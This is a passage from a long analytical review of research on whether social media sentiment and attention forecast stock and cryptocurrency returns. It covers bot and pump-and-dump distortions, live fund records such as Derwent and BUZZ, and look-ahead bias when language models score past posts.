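| Renault, chosen by computer | Finance dictionary | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Maximum entropy | Classifier | 2.0% | −0.1% |
| Harvard-IV | General dictionary | −0.7% | −0.9% |

Only the top two results for StockTwits were statistically significant, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Ballinari and Behrendt concluded that a good dictionary made for the purpose can compete with the neural networks then available. Language models have since become much better at reading such texts. The programs' daily scores for StockTwits also differed widely, with most pairs having correlations between 0.15 and 0.55, so researchers who use different programs are to some extent testing different signals.

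The best result has a test statistic of 2.94. Ballinari and Behrendt's tests are two-sided, so they count surprising losses as well as surprising gains. With 18 combinations of program and platform, the Bonferroni correction for such tests requires a statistic of about 3.0, so the best result just fails. They also combined the posts into daily scores in two ways but reported only one, because its results seemed more plausible. Counting both ways gives 36 combinations and raises the threshold to about 3.2. The reported score also mixes sentiment with attention. One favourable post gives a company a score of 0.69 and a thousand give it 6.91, even though the average tone is the same.

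Renault published his lists in 2017, so nobody could have used them for most of the period. Trading costs are a greater obstacle. A return of 6.3 per cent a year is 0.025 per cent a day. If half of each portfolio changes daily, the trader trades twice the value of one portfolio, and a cost of 0.02 per cent of the value traded would take 0.04 per cent a day. The gain would become a loss, even with shares in some of the largest companies in the world.

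The gain is also far below the 0.21 per cent a day that the figures in *The Social Signal* imply. The main reason is probably company size, because Ballinari and Behrendt included only companies that stayed in the S&P 500 for all seven years. Cookson and colleagues found larger effects of sentiment in small companies, which cost the most to trade.

### Forecasting how much prices will move

Forecasts of volatility have held up better than forecasts of returns, at least when researchers count posts. In *The impact of sentiment and attention measures on stock market volatility*, Audrino, Sigrist and Ballinari (2020) tested whether Twitter, StockTwits, news and search data improved forecasts that already used many economic and financial predictors. This is a demanding test because turbulent days usually follow one another, a pattern that can be forecast from prices alone. The most useful additions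 were the number of Google searches for financial terms and the number of StockTwits messages about a company. The improvements were statistically significant, but Audrino and co-authors considered them economically small.

The gain may be even smaller within the trading day. Ballinari and Behrendt cite earlier work by Behrendt and Schmidt, who found that Twitter sentiment had negligible economic value for forecasting intraday volatility.

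Neither result counts against the EMH, which restricts the average return but not volatility. The studies would challenge efficiency only if they showed that posts forecast volatility better than option prices do, and they do not show this.

In *A nonlinear impact*, Souza and Aste (2016) studied the daily number of bullish tweets about each of the Dow's 30 companies from March 2012 to March 2014. A Granger causality test, which looks for a linear relation, found that tweets helped to forecast returns for only three companies: Intel, Nike and Disney. Transfer entropy, a more general measure that also detects non-linear relations, added eight more.

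Transfer entropy measures whether past tweets change the probability distribution of tomorrow's returns, including its spread. It can therefore show a link for a company whose share price moves more after many tweets, even if the price rises as often as it falls. When Souza and Aste replaced returns with their absolute size, a simple model fitted better, as one would expect if much of the effect was volatility. About half of the companies still had a relation that the model could not explain, but Souza and Aste did not test whether a trader could have used it to predict the direction of prices.

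### Paid promotion and automated accounts

Some people post to move a stock's price. Antweiler and Frank's draft recounts the case of Jonathan Lebed, a 15-year-old who bought shares in small companies and then praised them on about 200 Yahoo message boards. Yahoo limited the number of messages from each address, so he rotated several accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of pretending to be more than one person. Antweiler and Frank studied 45 heavily traded companies partly to keep schemes like this out of their data.

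Small companies are easier targets for promoters because it takes little buying to raise their share prices. *Online talk*, a study of TheLion.com, a site that listed the ten most discussed shares, found that its users preferred thinly traded companies of very small value. Shares on the list at the market's close had an average abnormal return of 19.4 per cent that day. A reader who bought after seeing that list had already missed the rise and, if promoters had caused it, was buying the shares they were selling.

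On Seeking Alpha, promoters paid authors to write favourable articles under false pretences. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner studied articles that an undercover Securities and Exchange Commission investigation had exposed, and found that the articles had raised trading and prices. Such promotions produce a jump in attention and price followed by a fall, the pattern Cookson and colleagues found after high attention. Cookson and colleagues cannot distinguish promotion from honest enthusiasm in their data, but a forecaster who only wants to predict the fall may not need that distinction.

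Automated accounts also distort the signals. In 2019 Cresci and colleagues described "cashtag piggybacking", named after the cashtag, a dollar sign followed by a share's symbol. Groups of accounts posted tweets that mentioned little-known companies together with famous ones, so that people searching for the famous companies would see the tweets. A bot-detection program classified 71 per cent of the accounts behind suspicious tweets as bots.

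Researchers can filter out some piggybacking and bot posts. Cookson and colleagues kept only StockTwits messages about a single company, which excludes piggybacking, and dropped users who posted more than 1,000 messages in a day, though this would miss a bot that posts 50. Ballinari and Behrendt kept only messages with a single cashtag, which removed 62 per cent of their tweets and 36 per cent of their StockTwits messages. For most of the programs that measured sentiment, the filter strengthened the relation between StockTwits sentiment and small investors' buying the next day. It weakened the relation for Twitter, where many genuine posts name a company without using a cashtag.

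Platforms introduce look-ahead bias into the record of posts when they remove suspicious accounts. Twitter suspended 37 per cent of the suspected bots within a few months, which also removed their tweets. A researcher who downloads the data years later gets a cleaner record than traders saw at the time. StockTwits is less exposed to this bias because its users cannot delete their old posts.

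## Cryptocurrencies

A cryptocurrency, such as Bitcoin, is a digital asset whose transfers appear on a public ledger that many computers maintain together. If social media posts help to forecast any asset prices, they should help to forecast cryptocurrency prices.

Investors can use a company's earnings to estimate its value, but they have no agreed way to value a coin. According to *Cryptocurrency market efficiency revisited* (2025), many researchers blame this lack of a fundamental value for coins' high volatility. Liu and Tsyvinski (2021), in *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency*, found that coin returns move with measures of how many people use the coins, but not with the cost of producing them. If a coin is worth more when more people want it, online talk may contribute to its value as well as describe it.

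People also discuss coins constantly. About 90 per cent of cryptocurrencies have a Twitter account, compared with half of US public companies, according to research cited in *Social Media-Based Attention and the Cross-Section of Cryptocurrency Returns* (Maître, Pugachyov and Weigert, 2024). Many traders are private individuals, and professionals have trouble correcting their pricing mistakes because small coins are hard to sell short and futures exchanges close losing bets after quite small price moves.

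At a given Sharpe ratio, a more volatile strategy earns a higher return, which leaves more room for trading costs. From 2011 to May 2018, Bitcoin's daily return had a standard deviation of 5.55 per cent, against 0.94 per cent for American shares. A strategy as volatile as Bitcoin with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 would gain about 0.29 per cent a day, eight times as much as a strategy with the same ratio and the volatility of the euro-dollar rate.

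### Forecast success as a gauge of efficiency

The widest study, *Efficient market hypothesis on the blockchain* (Polyzos, Rubbaniy and Mazur, 2024), covers more than 8,000 coins. The researchers applied two standard text-analysis methods to 53.6 million tweets to identify what people were discussing each day. They then trained classifiers to forecast each coin's price movements and gauged market efficiency by how well the forecasts did. Efficiency was higher in the first six months after a coin's initial offering, its first sale to the public.

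Their abstract gives no hit rates and does not describe the test period, so it does not show whether the forecasts were out of sample. A six-month-old coin has only about 180 days of prices. If the researchers reserved a fifth of them for testing, the coin's hit rate would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Averaging over thousands of coins reduces this error less than their number suggests, because most of them rise and fall with Bitcoin.

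Under the semi-strong EMH, a successful forecast from public tweets counts against efficiency. If Polyzos and colleagues measured efficiency this way, their results mean that new coins are the hardest to forecast. If they instead counted successful forecasts as evidence of efficiency, as researchers have done for Bitcoin, their results mean that new coins are the easiest to forecast.

### Bitcoin keywords and the next day's price

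Wang and Gacesa (2023), in *Semi-strong Efficient Market of Bitcoin and Twitter*, collected 28.7 million English tweets tagged #Bitcoin or #BTC from 31 August 2017 to 31 August 2022, leaving out retweets, replies and known bots. They sorted the tweets by whether the price rose or fell in the following hour, four hours or day. They used a program to extract sets of 64 keywords from the tweets that came before the largest rises and falls. For each period, they averaged the keyword scores over all the tweets and entered the averages into LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. They trained it on a random 80 per cent of the periods and tested it on the rest.

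Wang and Gacesa's model got the direction of Bitcoin's price right for 88 to 92 per cent of the test hours and about 97.5 per cent of the 365 test days. In their introduction, they attribute more than 95 per cent of daily movements to public information, and they conclude that the Bitcoin market is semi-strong efficient.

The model used tweets from the previous period, whereas Janetzko's equation may have used same-day posts. The model's result is therefore a forecast, and the conclusion is backwards. In an efficient market, yesterday's tweets would give the right direction on about half of all days.

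The result is also implausible. If Bitcoin moves by 3 per cent a day, a trader who predicts the direction correctly 97.5 per cent of the time turns $1,000 into about $28 million in a year before costs. *The adaptive market hypothesis and the return predictability in the cryptocurrency markets* (2023) covered the 40 largest coins from 2013 to 2022 and found that, for most of them, past returns helped to forecast returns only for short spells.

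Part of the error probably arises because Wang and Gacesa chose the keywords before they set the test days aside, so tweets from some test days may have influenced the choice. This leak seems too small to explain 97.5 per cent. They had also sorted the tweets into separate files for rises and falls before scoring them. Any difference in how they processed the two files would let the classifier distinguish them without any information about the market.

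The accuracy figures fit this suspicion, though they don't prove it. The model was most accurate for days, with only about 1,460 training examples, and least accurate for hours, with about 35,000. But each day's average covers about 15,700 tweets and each hour's only about 650, and averaging more tweets makes a small constant difference between two files easier to detect. Wang and Gacesa repeated the test with a simpler algorithm and a 70–30 split, and got similar results, but neither change would remove the leaks. A better check would choose the words from tweets up to 2020, fix them, and forecast 2021 and 2022.

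### Explaining today's price and forecasting tomorrow's

In an efficient market, tweets would closely match same-day returns, because news moves the price and prompts tweets at the same time. They may also match because people are only commenting on a price that moved for other reasons, or because traders overreacted to the news, so only the returns after the posts can test the EMH. According to a summary by CAIA, an association for investment professionals, Kaminski found that early Bitcoin tweets mirrored the market without predicting it, which is compatible with efficiency.

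*Quantifying Market Efficiency* (2025), a similar study of the stock market, shows how a forecast performs when the EMH roughly holds. Its best classifier used the previous day's tweets and correctly forecast 56.0 per cent of rising days and 45.5 per cent of falling days. A classifier that ignored the tweets and forecast a rise on 56 per cent of days at random would, on average, get 56 per cent of rising days and 44 per cent of falling days right. The researchers concluded that the market is semi-efficient, which is a fair reading of a result this close to chance, but Wang and Gacesa drew nearly the same conclusion from a nearly perfect result.

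### Attention and later returns

In a 2018 working paper using data from January 2011 to May 2018, Liu and Tsyvinski found that attention strongly forecasts coin returns. When the number of tweets containing "Bitcoin" was one standard deviation higher, Bitcoin's return over the following week was 2.5 percentage points higher. Google searches gave a similar result. Bitcoin gained an average of 11.2 per cent in the week after a week in the top fifth for searches, compared with 1.1 per cent after a week in the bottom fifth.

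Trading costs are small compared with gains of this size, but simply holding Bitcoin is hard to beat. A trader who held it only after the weeks with the most searches would have held nothing in four weeks out of five, and would have earned an average of 2.2 per cent a week over the whole period. Holding Bitcoin throughout earned 3.8 per cent a week and had a higher yearly Sharpe ratio, about 1.7 against 1.4. Searches could still have helped the trader decide when to hold more.

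The investment research site CXO Advisory points out that these tests are in-sample. They also rely on one asset during a few very large booms. In *Out-of-sample forecasting of cryptocurrency returns*, Yae and Tian (2022) tested the well-known predictors of daily returns on Bitcoin, Ethereum and Ripple, and found that neither attention nor trading volume significantly predicted returns out of sample.

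Maître and colleagues had more data, with daily tweets about 165 coins from 2018 to 2022. They chose the largest coins at the end of 2017 and kept the 44 that later failed, which avoids most of the bias from studying only survivors. They compared each coin's number of tweets with its average over the previous 30 days. The table shows how much higher the return was when tweets were at twice their usual level, in percentage points:

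| Sample | Same day | Next day |
|---|---|---|
| All coins | +0.73 | +0.11 |
| Larger half of the coins | +1.03 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Smaller half | +0.43 | +0.09 |
| All coins, without known pump-and-dump events | +0.73 | +0.12 |

For the larger coins, attention rises with the price on the same day but, as the efficient market hypothesis implies, does not forecast the next day's return. Attention forecasts returns only for the small coins, which are the hardest to sell short. Maître and colleagues found neither a further gain nor a reversal two and three days later.

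Their regressions control for the return on the day of the posts, which Cookson and colleagues did not do for shares. This matters because a coin that gains 1 per cent today loses about 0.19 per cent tomorrow, other things equal. A coin with twice its usual tweets has typically gained 0.73 per cent that day, so the reversal takes back about 0.14 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.11 points that attention adds. A trader who bought the most tweeted-about coins and ignored that day's returns would therefore have gained roughly nothing.

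The trader could do better by comparing coins with similar returns that day. Buying the top tenth by attention and selling the bottom tenth short would gain about 0.4 per cent a day before trading costs, if the scores are normally distributed. *The Cryptocurrency Trend Factor Revisited* (2026) puts trading costs in its low-cost case at 0.3 per cent for long positions and 0.4 per cent for short ones, excluding borrowing fees and the effect of the trader's own orders on the price. Even if those rates cover both buying and selling, she would lose money if she replaced more than about 55 per cent of her holdings each day.

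Maître and colleagues also found that attention forecast returns better on days when at least one tweet about the coin had 100 or more likes and replies. But this count includes likes that arrived later, so a trader could not have known that day which tweets would become popular. People may also like a tweet because the price went up after it.

### Tests of sentiment

The results for the tone of posts are mixed. Kraaijeveld and De Smedt, in *The predictive power of public Twitter sentiment for forecasting cryptocurrency prices* (2020), ran Granger causality tests on the nine largest coins and found that sentiment had predictive power for some of them. If sentiment had no predictive power, nine independent tests at the 5 per cent level would still give at least one positive result 37 per cent of the time. They also estimated that bots posted at least 1 to 14 per cent of the tweets.

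In *What Makes Cryptocurrencies Special?*, Chen, Guo and Renault (2019) built a word list for cryptocurrencies and forecast the next day's return on CRIX, an index of the cryptocurrency market. They reported an R-squared of 2.74 per cent in sample and 3.15 per cent out of sample. By the earlier conversion, and with 365 trading days a year, the second figure implies a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 3.4 before costs. A ratio that high is hard to believe for a public signal, and forecasts usually get worse out of sample.

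Recent tests at shorter horizons found almost no predictability. *Bitcoin Price Direction Prediction via Regime-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion of Social Sentiment* (Haroon, 2026) combined past prices with the sentiment of Reddit posts, giving sentiment more weight in volatile periods. Haroon trained the model on data up to June 2025 and tested it on 1,345 hours from July to September 2025. It correctly forecast the direction of the price over the next three hours 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 51.0 per cent for forecasting a rise every time. Over six hours it was correct 48.4 per cent of the time. Haroon presents this design as necessary for such forecasts, but these hit rates do not suggest a profitable strategy, even before trading costs.

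Baquero (2026), in *Bitcoin Price Prediction*, reviewed 23 studies and found some evidence that models beat a no-change forecast at daily horizons, but not at hourly or monthly ones. He doubts that the daily gains survive trading costs. He considers the strongest case for using text to be a 2025 study by Gurgul and co-authors, who used a language model to label news and social media posts as bullish or bearish. Adding the labels raised profits and Sharpe ratios in rolling tests on daily data that ended in March 2023. The study's benchmark was buying and holding the coins, and it did not report booms and slumps separately. It also combined news with posts, so the contribution of the posts alone is unclear.

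Statistically significant forecasts often fail to produce trading profits. Arain and Snudden, whom Baquero also reviews, used 12 predictors to make daily Bitcoin forecasts from October 2021 to February 2024, using only data available at the time. Only a dollar index and a Chinese share index produced significant trading profits, and only when prices were volatile.

The best recent result for attention comes from Guidolin and Ionta's *Predictive sorting of cryptocurrencies based on fundamentals and sentiment*, which used weekly data and found that a measure based on Google searches, rather than posts, performed strongly out of sample across 40 coins. This conflicts with Yae and Tian's result, perhaps because attention helps to forecast prices over weeks but not days, as Liu and Tsyvinski's estimates also suggest.

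### Pump-and-dump groups

Some posts forecast a coin's price because the people who write them are about to move it. In a pump-and-dump scheme, the organizers quietly buy a small coin and then announce its name at an agreed time to a group on a messaging service such as Telegram or Discord. Members rush to buy, the price jumps, and the organizers sell to them. Promoters of shares in small companies use the same method, but coins make it easier because they trade around the clock.

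Suppose the organizers of a pump-and-dump scheme buy a coin at $1.00 and announce it at 6 pm. The price reaches $1.50 within a minute and is back at $1.00 by 6.30. In a backtest on one-minute data, a trader who buys at the price recorded when the message appeared and sells at the peak gains 50 per cent. An outsider who sees the message and buys at $1.40 loses 29 per cent if she still holds the coin at 6.30. Hourly data do not show the rise and fall, because the price is the same at 6 pm and 7 pm.

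Before the announcement, the coin's name is private information, so profits from knowing it do not contradict the semi-strong EMH. After the announcement, anyone who sees the message can expect the price to fall, and in a fully efficient market it would not have risen so far. Few people can profit from the expected fall, because they would have to borrow a small coin and sell it short within seconds.

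These schemes could also distort studies of ordinary posts. Maître and colleagues checked this by removing events listed by Ardia and Bluteau, and the link between attention and the next day's return did not weaken. They say they removed 3,237 coin-weeks, but their number of daily observations fell by only about 3,200, so they seem to have removed single days. The days of secret buying before each announcement may therefore still be in the data.

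An outsider could look for that secret buying instead of the posts, since a small coin with no news rarely attracts a sudden run of purchases. But a model trained on past schemes depends on the habits of a few organizers, who can change the coin, the hour or the messaging service. The outsider's own purchases would also push up the price, so a strategy that works with $500 may fail with $50,000.

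## Real-money records and scoring with language models

A fund that trades on posts with real money leaves a record that its managers cannot revise. The signal, the model and the price exist before anyone knows the outcome, so no later post can leak into an earlier forecast. The fund also pays the actual costs of trading.

A live record can still reflect luck. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1 after one year of trading and 0.45 after five, just as in a backtest. Funds also charge fees, and they close for reasons unrelated to their signals. The known cases are also a poor sample, because a trader with a working signal has little reason to describe it, and most of the public record comes from firms that were looking for customers.

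### The Twitter hedge fund

Derwent Capital Markets, the London firm that hired two researchers from the Twitter mood study, opened its fund on 1 July 2011, according to HedgeNordic's *Twitter Hedge Fund Launched* (2011). Ahram Online's *Could Twitter predict the stock market?* reported that the fund had $40 million in seed capital and beat the S&P 500 by more than three percentage points in July. According to TNW's *That Twitter-based hedge fund?* (2012), the firm told the Financial Times that it had liquidated the fund a month after the launch, with a return of 1.86 per cent.

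A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from one month of trading has a standard error of about 3.5, so the fund's good start is no evidence for the signal. The return was also modest compared with what the 86.7 per cent accuracy that had made the fund famous would imply. If the Dow moves by 0.7 per cent on an average day, a trader who bets all her capital and is right that often earns about 11 per cent in a month, though Derwent may have bet only a small part of its capital.

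Paul Hawtin, the founder, blamed the closure on the fund-raising climate. In an email to Institutional Investor, he wrote that London's FTSE index had lost 1,000 points in ten days in August 2011, when the United States lost its top credit rating, and that investors had become completely averse to risk. His explanation is plausible, so the closure is little evidence of whether trading on tweets worked.

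In January 2013 the firm, by then called DCM Capital, opened a platform that sold its mood readings to small traders, still advertising 87.6 per cent accuracy, the misprinted figure from the study's abstract. A month later it put itself up for auction. According to IR Impact's *DCM Capital auctions itself online* (2013), the guide price was almost £5 million, the platform had cost £350,000 to build, and the bidding closed at £120,000. At the advertised accuracy, £350,000 would have grown to £5 million in a little over two years of trading, so the owners would have had no reason to sell.

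Lachanski and Pav describe the auction as a sale for about £120,000, but the bids were not binding. LeapRate's *DCM Capital follow up* reports that talks with another potential buyer, a Spanish start-up, ended without a deal and that the platform then shut down. Hawtin moved to a new asset management firm that also promised to find trading opportunities in social media.

### A fund that bought fear

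In June 2006 Richard Peterson, a psychiatrist in California, began trading a small portfolio based on stock message boards. His program counted words that expressed fear in posts about 30 large companies, then bought shares in the two companies with the most such words and sold short the two with the fewest. Peterson told Private Equity Wire that the portfolio earned 17 per cent a year over eighteen months.

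His MarketPsy Long-Short Fund opened with $1 million on 2 September 2008, two weeks before Lehman Brothers failed. It balanced its purchases and short sales so that movements of the whole market would roughly cancel out. According to RealClearMarkets (2011), the fund returned 28 per cent from its opening to the end of 2010, while the S&P 500 lost 1.6 per cent. A safe investment is a fairer benchmark than the S&P 500 for a fund meant to be neutral to the market. Short-term American government bills paid almost nothing in those years, so a gain of about 11 per cent a year is still good.

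The fund made nearly all of its gain in its first nine months. Peterson told Private Equity Wire that it returned 51 per cent after fees in that period, though the Los Angeles Times' *Pro stock traders looking to Twitter, Facebook for tips* (2012) gives 40 per cent. He then adjusted the formula to improve it, and the fund lost 1 per cent a month for the next fifteen months. The adjustment may have overfitted the formula, making it look better on past data but do worse on new data. Alternatively, the early gain may have been luck.

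The fund traded on reversals like the one Tetlock found after pessimistic newspaper columns. In April 2009, for example, message boards filled with worry that swine flu would hurt airlines, and American Airlines' shares fell by 13 per cent in a day. The fund bought them three days later at $4.81 and sold them within a week at $5.95. But the shares that had fallen furthest rebounded strongly that spring, and a trader who bought the biggest losers without reading any posts would probably also have done well. The fund's signals also drew on news stories, company filings and interviews with executives, so it is unknown how much of the profit came from posts.

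Peterson closed the fund at the end of 2010 and sold the data to other traders instead. Lachanski and Pav quote a journalist's view that nobody abandons a strategy because it makes too much money. That is a little unfair to a fund of this size, because a 2 per cent management fee on $1 million brings in $20,000 a year, which would not support one manager, let alone three.

### Sentiment funds on the stock exchange

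Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors buy and sell like shares, give a better record because they publish their value every day. The best known ETF that follows social media is the VanEck Social Sentiment ETF, or BUZZ. Sprott (2016), a Canadian asset manager, launched a forerunner in April 2016 that took the 100 most-mentioned American shares each month and held the 25 with the most bullish posts. It ended in 2019 after averaging only $9 million in assets, according to Monchau's *A New ETF Named BUZZ Wants to Ride the Reddit-Trading Revolution*.

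VanEck revived the idea on 2 March 2021, five weeks after the GameStop squeeze. Its new fund, BUZZ, holds the 75 large companies with the most positive scores, drawn from social media, news articles and blogs. By the end of October 2026 it had returned 5.29 per cent a year, against 14.20 per cent for the S&P 500 with dividends, according to VanEck. An investment of $10,000 at the start had grown to about $13,400, compared with $21,200 in an index fund with no fees. BUZZ then lost 15 per cent by 25 November.

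The yearly returns from PortfoliosLab's *BUZZ vs. ^GSPC* show how the shortfall came about:

| Year | BUZZ | S&P 500, without dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, from March | −0.9% | +26.5% |
| 2022 | −47.7% | −19.4% |
| 2023 | +54.6% | +24.2% |
| 2024 | +33.7% | +23.3% |
| 2025 | +30.6% | +16.4% |

BUZZ beat the index in each of the three years from 2023 to 2025. It still lagged over the whole period, because a fund that loses 48 per cent has to gain 91 per cent to recover. The gap between the two columns has a standard deviation of about 26 points a year, so after five and a half years the average gap has a standard error of about 11 points. A shortfall of 9 points a year could therefore be bad luck. The record does rule out a large and steady advantage.

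Costs explain little of the gap. The fund charges 0.76 per cent a year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *VanEck’s ETF Popped 33% By Leveraging Wisdom Of The Crowds* (2026) gives its turnover as 202 per cent, which means it replaces its holdings about twice a year. At 0.05 per cent per trade, this costs about 0.2 per cent a year. Even without costs, the index that BUZZ follows returned only 5.64 per cent a year.

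That index's reported returns are much higher for the years before the fund existed. VanEck reports 16.14 per cent a year over the ten years to October 2026, slightly above the S&P 500's 15.44. Excluding the period since March 2021, the index returned about 31 per cent a year, while the S&P 500 returned about 17. An investor who bought the fund in 2021 because of that record got the much lower returns that followed. Some of the early figures may be a reconstruction, since the rules changed from 25 shares to 75, but even figures recorded at the time would mislead, because fund companies launch products after the idea behind them has done well. In March 2021, shares popular on social media had just had their best year.

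Roundhill Investments launched a fund called MEME in December 2021, which chose companies by social media activity and by how many investors had sold them short. It closed two years later with $2.6 million in assets, about 60 per cent behind the S&P 500, according to Advisor Perspectives (2023). Roundhill opened a new, actively managed MEME fund on 8 October 2025. That one lost 29 per cent in the year to 23 October 2026, by the figures in ETF Central's *Roundhill Meme Stock ETF*, while the S&P 500 gained about 12 per cent in the year to the end of that month. (The SoFi Social 50 ETF, which journalists often put in the same group, holds the shares most popular with the broker's own customers. It does not use posts.)

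None of these funds fairly tests the signal that Cookson and colleagues found in individual shares. In that study, sentiment forecast the next day's return, but BUZZ adjusts its holdings once a month. The funds also favour heavily discussed companies, and high attention came before weeks of losses. Daniel Sotiroff, a Morningstar analyst, points out in The Daily Upside's *Leaning into Feels, These ETFs Test the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) that sentiment largely reflects which shares have done well lately, so these funds behave rather like momentum funds, which buy recent winners.

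### Returns after publication

In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff published the standard measurement of how much a pattern fades once investors know of it, an effect Timmermann and Granger had predicted. They took 97 variables that academic studies had reported as predictors of share returns and tracked each one past the end of its original sample. Returns from these predictors were 26 per cent lower after the sample ended but before publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication, both compared with the original sample. The first figure is roughly an upper limit on how much of the original result was statistical luck, since few traders knew of the predictors yet. The further drop suggests that investors read the studies and traded on them.

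Later work is more favorable to the original studies. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen concluded in 2023 that most published predictors replicate and also work in data from 93 countries. Both findings can be true if most predictors are real but weaker than first reported.

If the market-wide social media signals with a Sharpe ratio of about 1 lost 58 per cent of their return, their ratio would fall to about 0.4, and an investor would need more than twenty years of trading to tell that from zero. Older predictors had decades of data, whereas most social media studies have less than ten years. Professional traders were also looking at posts early. Rochester Cahan of Deutsche Bank told RealClearMarkets in 2011 that returns from conventional data had slowly eroded as quantitative investing grew, which had driven traders towards less scrutinized sources such as sentiment.

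### From a post to a position

Large language models have replaced the word lists and trained classifiers that produced most of the scores in the studies of individual shares. These programs are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and they can follow instructions in ordinary language.

A sentiment dictionary may count "great" as positive in a post that reads "Great, another guidance cut. Just what I needed." A researcher can instead ask a language model whether the post is good, bad or neutral for the company's share price, and score the answer as +1, −1 or 0. Many models also give a probability for each possible answer. If "good" gets 0.05 and "bad" gets 0.85, the researcher can use the difference, −0.80, which reflects how clear the post is as well as its direction.

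An investor averages the scores of all posts about each company up to a fixed time, such as half an hour before the market closes. If three companies score +0.30, −0.10 and −0.20, the average is zero, and she can take positions in proportion to the scores. For example, she can buy $100 of the first and sell short $33 of the second and $67 of the third. She holds them for a day, then repeats the process. Posts can also be labelled in more detail than good or bad. *Event-Aware Sentiment Factors from LLM-Augmented Financial Tweets* (2025) builds trading signals from tweets that a model has labelled, and *Predicting Stock Price Movement with LLM-Enhanced Tweet Emotion Analysis* (2025) uses the emotions in tweets.

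Scoring posts with a language model involves a choice at every step, and researchers can easily try new instructions. If a researcher tests fifty wordings of an instruction and reports only the best, the result may be due to chance, as it may be when a researcher tests fifty individual words as predictors.

Most of the evidence that language models score sentiment better comes from news rather than social media posts. In *Sentiment trading with large language models*, Kirtac and Germano (2024) reported that the OPT model predicted share returns from news with 74.4 per cent accuracy, far ahead of Loughran and McDonald's dictionary. That result is suspect, because the same accuracy on a single asset would mean a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 6.

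*Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) tested six scoring methods on 190,236 observations from June 2024 to January 2026. The best of the six was LLaMA-3, which Meta had released before this period, so its training data could not have included those returns. Its scores predicted the next day's return, with a coefficient 6.4 standard errors above zero. The coefficient for FinBERT, the financial model that Adams and colleagues used on tweets, was about half as large, and the dictionary's was about a sixth as large and not significant.

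The ranking is believable, but some of the other figures are inconsistent. LLaMA-3's typical forecast error is 25 per cent smaller than the dictionary's, but R-squared values of 5.2 per cent for LLaMA-3 and 0.6 per cent for the dictionary imply a reduction of only about 2 per cent for the same returns. An R-squared of 5 per cent would also be extremely large for daily forecasts of individual shares.

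The gain from using language models looks smaller for social media posts. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) scored WallStreetBets posts about GameStop, AMC and Nokia with a language model and with the VADER word list. The model's scores were somewhat more strongly related to returns, but neither method predicted much of the next day's return. The three companies are also a risky choice for such a test, because they are known for price jumps that had already happened.

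### Hindsight inside the model

Scoring old posts with a newer language model creates look-ahead bias that careful data handling cannot remove. If a researcher scores posts from 2021 with a model whose training text ends in 2023, the model has been trained on news stories about what the shares did next, even if every post she gives it dates from before the trade.

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of Kodak. In July 2020, the US government announced a planned loan to help the company make drug ingredients. The shares rose by 318 per cent the day after the headline, and a model shown that headline rated the news as good with full confidence. The model may have inferred that a large loan helps a small company, or it may have reproduced a famous event from its training text, and its answer would be the same in either case.

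Even a little hindsight can ruin a backtest. Suppose a worthless signal gets 50 of every 100 daily calls right, and hindsight corrects two of the wrong ones. The hit rate rises to 52 per cent, which gives a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 on a single asset, and spreading the bets over hundreds of companies multiplies that ratio.

#### How much a model can recall

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured recall directly by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with an October 2023 knowledge cutoff, the name of a series and a date and asking for the value. It reproduced some closing levels of the S&P 500 exactly and unemployment rates to a tenth of a point. For individual shares, recall was better for prominent companies and recent dates. They found no recall for dates after the cutoff.

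Telling the model to ignore later information didn't help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, then asked whether American economic growth in particular quarters would exceed 2.5 per cent. It was right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before 2010, 98.0 per cent for quarters between 2010 and its real training cutoff, and 40 per cent for quarters after that cutoff.

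They also argue on theoretical grounds that results from a model's training period cannot show whether it has forecasting skill. Once a model has seen the outcomes, a correct answer could come from memory, and a poor one could come from a model that is merely acting as if it did not know. Their warning covers sentiment scoring, since a reader in 2007 might call an article about housing optimistic while a reader who knows about the 2008 crash calls it negative. A post from late 2020 saying that GameStop has too many short sellers raises the same difficulty, because it sounded like bad news about the company at the time, but a model trained later may well label it bullish. Embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text, also contained traces of later outcomes, so feeding them to a separate classifier does not reliably avoid the problem.

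Sarkar and Vafa, whom Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite, had earlier found a simpler sign that language models use knowledge of later events. When asked about the risks companies faced before the pandemic, Llama models named COVID-19.

#### Masking the names

Researchers can remove a company's name from a text to reduce the risk that a model recognizes the company. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) did this with news headlines and GPT-3.5. The masked headlines gave better trading results than the originals, even within the model's training period. If the model had been exploiting its memory of prices, removing the names should have made the results worse. The paper's proposed explanation is a "distraction effect", in which the model's general impressions of a company interfere with its reading of the headline.

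Lopez-Lira and colleagues are more doubtful about masking. They removed names, numbers, places and dates from the transcript of a furniture company's earnings call, and GPT-4o still identified the company, Ethan Allen, along with the quarter and the year. It also recognized every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The two studies don't really conflict, because a transcript contains far more clues than a headline, and GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-3.5. Posts are short like headlines, but they are full of slang and running jokes specific to one share and one month, so a masked post about "diamond hands" and a video-game shop is still identifiable.

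A third approach measures the bias without removing it. The recall test in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* gives the model only a company's name and a date, without any news, to see what it can reproduce. If the model's forecasts are better for the companies and dates it recalls best, memory accounts for some of their accuracy. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) examines a headline signal worth 0.21 per cent the next day between 2012 and 2023. It uses 2024 as a control period because the model has nothing to recall from after its cutoff.

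#### Training on dated text

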